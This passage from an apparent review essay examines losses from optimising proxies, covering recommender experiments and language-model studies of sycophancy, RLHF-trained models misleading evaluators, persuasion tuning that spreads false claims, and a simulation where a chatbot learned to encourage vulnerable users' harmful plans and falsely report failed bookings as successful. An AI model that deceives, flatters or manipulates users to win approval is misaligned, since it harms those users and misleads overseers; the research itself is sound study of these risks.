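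The political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24 standard deviations), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations). Readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings bring users back, but it made them both happier and angrier.

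### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user had rated highest. This selection guaranteed that the feed would score highest on stated preference, so its results on other outcomes are more informative. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranked feed, and more happiness.

The drop in partisan content came almost entirely from showing people fewer tweets from the other side. People also saw fewer attacks on their own side, but about as many attacks on their opponents. A platform that also wants users to see opposing views might count this as a loss, but it would miss the loss if it replaced clicks with survey answers and measured nothing else.

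A small change to the method mostly avoided the problem. With only three possible ratings, many tweets tied, and Milli and colleagues had broken the ties at random. When they instead broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile, users saw much less hostile content without seeing more from their own side.

A working platform would probably achieve less than Milli and colleagues did, because they ranked tweets by users' actual answers, while a platform has to rely mostly on predicted answers, which can be far less accurate. But they chose from only twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked, and a platform could choose from far more.

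The audit's main weakness is that it measured a single moment. Ranking influences whom people follow and what they post, so the chronological feed already contains some of the algorithm's effects, and the comparison may understate them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%).

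Feeling worse about political opponents after reading a tweet may not lead to a lasting change. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues, which tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram for between two weeks and three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party. Like the audit, that study could not measure changes in what everyone posts.

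A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, reports that the feed amplifies engaging content that conflicts with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. One possible reason is that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm treats each reply as a sign of interest. If so, the proxy fails in the causal way Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because replies no longer come from approval. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

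Designers may be able to avoid the loss while giving up little of the outcome they optimise for. Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts down the feed on X did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an ignored outcome necessarily gets worse only if it competes with the proxy for resources. These results suggest that civility and engagement compete less than one might fear, although likes and shares are only part of engagement.

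### Sleep reminders that kept people awake

In an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, the system moved an outcome in the opposite direction from the one its operators intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign from spring 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random tenth of users, until each user had received one reminder.

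Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Over the eight days of the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. People typically spend 1.8 hours a day on the platform, so the increase in total use is a little over two minutes a day.

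After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six more weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. A test that stopped when the campaign did would have shown the increase but not how long it lasted.

Random assignment makes the average effects credible. The researchers treated each user's eight days as separate observations, which probably makes their standard errors too small. But even if a user's eight days carried only as much information as one, the rise in total use would still be more than four standard errors from zero. Users who never used the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no effect, and neither did live-streaming, which this ranking does not control.

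The explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that it changed what it showed after learning from their responses to the reminders. The kinds of video that gained most in people's feeds were those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign, which supports this explanation. People also became more likely to watch what the recommender offered, across nearly all kinds of video. The researchers attribute this to better matching within each kind.

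They also predicted that the feed would change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern. The share of celebrity videos rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the middle groups and barely changed in the group that had seen the most. But the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so they add little support. The researchers also cannot rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app.

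The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The researchers estimate that a single reminder of under thirty seconds raised late-night use by 93% among people who saw it because of the campaign. That estimate is valid only if the campaign affected people solely through the reminder, and nobody has repeated the experiment on another platform.

The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, and by that measure it clearly made things worse. The platform did not record users' sleep or well-being, so it is unclear whether they were worse off. Some may have lost sleep, while others may have found videos they liked better at an hour when they would have been awake anyway. Luo and colleagues leave the effect on welfare open and suggest adding surveys to such experiments.

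### Choosing a proxy for its effect on sales

Alibaba's product search illustrates a loss from using one proxy when a better one is available. The company wants each shopper to spend more over several days, but its search engine has to score one product at a time. Its conventional proxy multiplies the chance of a click, the chance of a purchase after a click and the expected value of the purchase. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, replaced this proxy with one they chose for its estimated causal effect on spending.

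Their system starts from 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or of a purchase worth more than 100. One model chooses how to weight these predictions for each shopper and search, which gives every product a score. A second model predicts the shopper's spending over four days from her characteristics and the average score, P, of the products shown to her. Training then adjusts the weights to increase

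(E[Y(1.05P)] − E[Y(P)]) / E[Y(P)]

which is the predicted percentage rise in spending, Y, when the average score rises by 5%. A proxy that merely correlates with spending, because heavy spenders have high scores anyway, should do badly on this measure.

On past data, the predicted rise was 5.3% with this method and 2.2% when the researchers trained the weights to identify high spenders. This comparison is weak evidence because the second model learned from ordinary search logs, so its predictions can reflect correlations rather than effects if it lacks information about the shopper. The researchers also used that model both to tune the weights and to evaluate them, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the model's errors, as can happen with a reward model.

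The causal part of the training may also matter less than the headline comparison suggests. Used alone, it gave a predicted rise of 3.1%. A supplementary objective, which only rewards scores that rank shoppers by their spending after adjusting for their characteristics, gave 4.8% on its own.

A 41-day randomised test provides better evidence. Shoppers whose results were ranked using the new proxy spent 0.36% more than those whose results were ranked using the conventional one. If that figure is accurate, Alibaba was losing that much in sales by using the conventional proxy instead of the new one, and regret against the best possible ranking would be at least as large. Sales rose, so this loss was a shortfall against the alternative rather than a decline.

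Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval or number of shoppers for the test, so readers cannot judge how precise the 0.36% is. Spending varies widely between shoppers. If its standard deviation were five times its average, reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 31 million shoppers in each group, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. Alibaba might well have that many, but the paper should have reported the number.

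Clicks also rose by 0.36% in the test, and purchases by 0.12%. This means the average purchase was worth about 0.24% more, and shoppers made slightly fewer purchases per click. Most of the gain therefore came from more expensive purchases. The reported results do not cover whether shoppers were happier with these purchases or returned more of them. The training target was four days' spending, so it could not reflect regret a month after a purchase.

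### What Netflix can say about its viewers

Netflix's researchers have estimated how much people watch because of its recommendations, but have not put a value on that viewing. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* models two million American users who each day watch one of about 7,000 titles or nothing. In the model, recommending a title adds to its appeal, and the rest comes from the viewer's taste, which the researchers infer from past viewing.

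They then used the model to predict viewing under other recommenders. Engagement would be 4% lower with matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used ten years earlier, which describes viewers and titles by a small set of learned traits. It would be 12% lower if everyone saw the most popular titles, and 16% lower with random recommendations.

These are model predictions, because Netflix did not give anyone the three alternatives. The researchers assume that, once the model accounts for the information available to the recommender, the remaining differences in what the recommender shows are unrelated to what people want to watch. They checked the model against an experiment that randomly showed more or less of certain categories. Its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results. This is good support for the model, but randomly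 changing the mix of categories is a much smaller change than replacing the whole recommender. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

The study also shows why counting views of recommended titles would exaggerate the recommender's effect. A viewer to whom Netflix recommends a title is much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who doesn't get the recommendation. About 51% of that difference exists because the recommender picks people who already like such titles. Another 42% exists because a recommendation influences those people more, and the remaining 7% is the effect it would have on anybody.

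None of this measures how much viewers value the extra viewing. Subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so Netflix cannot use prices to tell how much a title is worth to them. The researchers note that engagement and variety correlate with retention, and that higher retention should also reflect greater benefit to viewers, but they do not quantify that benefit.

Such an estimate is easier to make in a shop because goods have prices. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) summarises a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. Personalised rankings increased this surplus substantially compared with showing everyone the bestsellers, although the gains were uneven. These estimates of value are based on what people choose, so they would not show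 the loss if a ranking led people to choose things they later regretted.

### Comparing the findings

| Study | Decline | Shortfall or regret | Differences between groups | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues | No earlier system to compare | Places went to less sick patients | Black patients lost places | Health lost |
| Milli and colleagues | For political tweets | Stated value rose little while time spent rose | Political and other tweets differ | Long-run effects |
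| Luo and colleagues | Late-night use rose instead of falling | Campaign missed its aim | Only people up late were affected | Sleep and well-being |
| Zhang and colleagues | None in sales | Old proxy earned 0.36% less | Not reported | Buyers' satisfaction |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | None in predicted engagement | Cannot tell | Titles of middling popularity gain most | Value to viewers |

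The most precise studies measured what platforms log automatically, such as hours, clicks and sales. Milli and colleagues had a more direct measure of what people value, but for only 806 people at one point in time. Facebook's two-year test of ranking without quality terms is still the clearest case of a proxy rising at first and the main outcome falling later. Even in that test, the main outcome was activity on the platform.

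Combining the two kinds of measurement would not have required a very large survey. In the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night use rose by 0.057 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an equally large effect on how rested people feel would take about 4,900 survey answers from each group, or roughly 5% of the users whose data Luo and colleagues analysed. Detecting an effect the size of the rise in total use, 0.02 standard deviations, would take about 39,000 answers from each group.

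## What losses have been measured in language models?

Some outcomes of a language model are easier to check than a video platform's effect on its users' sleep, because many questions have verified answers and code can be tested. Several teams have compared the gains in approval or persuasion from tuning with the losses in accuracy, and a few have measured effects on the people who used the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached far more people than any of these experiments, but OpenAI did not estimate the loss in its account of the update.

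### The GPT-4o update and the effects of flattery

The offline tests that reassured OpenAI before the launch covered the model's personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some experts who tried the model by hand warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

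OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. It believes that the changes in this update together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, changing the weights on the reward signals was enough to cause the loss, as with the restaurant software described by Cross and colleagues, without anyone dropping an outcome from the reward.

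OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the withdrawal. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission in that post that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

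Besides adding tests for sycophancy, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test results were good. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. These changes give more weight to testers' impressions, the only signal that had been right. But testers only see what the model writes, so they would not notice if its advice made users behave worse afterwards.

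Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured some of those later effects in two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users, and responded as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic version than after the non-sycophantic one, on scales from 1 to 7.

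| Outcome | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who ran this experiment and recorded only ratings would have launched the version that made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The sycophantic answers may have had this effect because they mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

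The loss is easier to interpret in the first experiment, because Reddit's verdict provides a rough standard for who was at fault. The second has no such standard, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. Both experiments compare two chatbots, without a group that used neither, so the other chatbot may have caused part of the difference by encouraging people to make amends. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so some people who meant to apologise may never have done so.

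Cheng and colleagues designed their chatbot to flatter users, so their experiments show the effects of flattery but not whether tuning on approval produces it. They did check that the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster, 11 commercial models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

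### Errors against verified answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's approval with verified correctness before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Training used automatic proxies for approval. For question answering, these were two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the proxy was whether a program passed its two simplest tests.

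The researchers then asked 35 people to judge answers to the reading questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each.

| Task and proxy | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
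| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The tuned reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more convincing invented evidence. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later undermined these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the version published by ICLR Blogposts, they add that they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive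 to mislead people.

The human evaluators in the 2024 study did approve more wrong answers from those particular models. It is now doubtful whether ordinary training would produce such models. One corrected experiment is not enough to show whether the other results hold, but until somebody repeats those experiments, the figures in the table are not a usable estimate of how much correctness a developer loses by training on approval.

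There is better-controlled evidence that models lose accuracy when developers make them friendlier. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 real exchanges between people and chatbots and rewrote each answer to sound warmer while keeping its content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. This training had no score to maximise, so warmth was its target but not a proxy that it could exploit.

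The researchers gave each question to a model before and after the training. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on requests involving conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall average rise was 7.4 points, and the original error rates were between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any of these averages.

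Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations for the errors. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations does not by itself make a model less accurate. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the difference in error rates to 7.0 points.

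Standard tests would mostly not have revealed the rise in medical errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

### Persuasion and popularity

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) optimised models for persuasion and checked whether the models' claims were true. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. Participants reported their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a subset of these,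 its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

To make some models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n sampling with a small *n*. Choosing the best of 12 replies moves a model by only about 1.6 nats, by the formula given earlier.

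| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, added to open Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The first row is the cleanest measurement because the models differed in only one way, which the researchers controlled. The last row shows a larger loss, but OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so the comparison does not show what caused it.

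These percentages understate how much false material people saw, because the more persuasive models also made more claims. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and tuning would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Conversations in those conditions contained 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. So the inaccurate share nearly doubled, but the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose about sevenfold, from 0.9 to 6.6.

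The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, persuasion rose with the number of claims but, when that number was held constant, did not rise with the number that were false. Perhaps a model that has to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could penalise false claims without losing much persuasion, but the researchers did not train a model that way.

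About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later. The study did not establish whether participants also came to believe the false claims, which is the loss that would matter most to them. Participants were paid, and most people may not choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, each with 8 billion parameters, to compete for an audience. A model wrote two messages about a product, a political candidate or a news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the messages, and training made the model more likely to write the one most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. GPT-4o then judged how many messages contained each of five harms. The table shows the results for text feedback.

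| Harm | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The abstract presents these changes as relative increases, including 188.6% more disinformation for Qwen on social media, but omits that disinformation fell for Llama on the same task. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from the simpler training method with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing from text feedback. That increase in deceptive marketing, from 2.3% to 2.6% across 1,024 test products, amounts to about three extra sales pitches. The researchers ran the GPT-4o judge three times, and in two of those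 runs it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training.

When El and Zou described the simulated audience by traits such as age and income instead of by biography, two of the five harms did not increase on average. The rise in populism was the most consistent, occurring for both models with both training methods and both audiences. Populism is also the harm most open to dispute. They acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public feeling, but count it as harmful because it often oversimplifies issues and divides people.

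In the one test of the models' appeal that involved real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the gain in the simulation. The evidence on harm is weaker. People checked GPT-4o's judgements on only 20 examples of each harm, too few to show how often it wrongly flags harmless messages. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, those errors could account for most of the misrepresentation it found.

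### Harm concentrated in a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that was trained on the approval of simulated users. It became harmful towards a small minority of them and continued to treat everyone else well. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, and another language model predicted whether they would approve of its answer. Most users approved of sound advice, but "gameable" users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Each conversation included background on the user, and the background for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

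The chatbot started out giving safe advice. After several rounds of training on approval, it encouraged the gameable users' harmful plans, even when these users made up only 2% of the total. It did so because encouraging them and giving the other 98% sound advice gets the most approval. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently even when the background did not describe anyone as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

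For gameable users, the training raises approval on average but lowers welfare. If the chatbot went from never encouraging these users, who make up 2% of all users, to encouraging them in 80% of their conversations, the rate among all users would rise by only 1.6 percentage points.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the harmful advice. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

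Williams and colleagues also had another model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in one where the chatbot's travel-booking tool always failed, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Without the filter, it learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded.

Reading a random sample of real conversations would be a better check than a general test, and 150 of them would very probably include at least one affected user. A reader would probably recognise encouragement to take drugs, as the researchers' language-model judges usually did. But those judges often missed subtler behaviour, such as discouraging a booking, and a human reader might too.

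The simulation shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group of users, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected harmful answers to win approval, and decided how the gameable users would react. They cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence of similar effects with real people. Carroll, who co-led the simulation, later helped find the bugs in that study, so it is now much weaker evidence.

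The studies differ in whether people or models supplied the responses, and in whether the researchers looked for uneven effects.

| Study | Who responded to the model | How researchers judged the outcome | Effects by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | People | Participants' own answers | By personality, demographics and attitudes to AI |
| Wen and colleagues | People | Verified answers | By evaluator only |
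| Ibrahim and colleagues | Nobody (scripted questions) | GPT-4o, with human checks | By what the user's message expressed |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People | Participants' opinions, and a model's accuracy ratings | For persuasion, by initial opinion |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences, and people in one test | GPT-4o, with human checks | None |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Mostly GPT-4o-mini | Gameable users and others |

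Ibrahim and colleagues added personal remarks to questions, such as an expression of sadness or of admiration for the model. Warmth training raised errors by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 6.8 points when there was no remark, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration. If the user also stated a false belief, the warm models were more likely to agree with it. People who turn to a friendly chatbot when they are unhappy may therefore get the least reliable answers, although they may ask different questions from those in the test.

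Cheng and colleagues found that adjusting for participants' traits hardly changed the effect of flattery, and suggest that anyone can be susceptible. Their experiments established an average effect but were too small to show that it is similar for everyone. In the experiment on people's own conflicts, flattery lowered willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.75. With that precision, the effects on two equal halves of the participants would have to differ by about 0.76 points, more than the average effect, to be detected 80% of the time. The effect on a minority of 2%, or 16 of the 800 participants, would have to differ from the effect on the rest by about 2.7 points.
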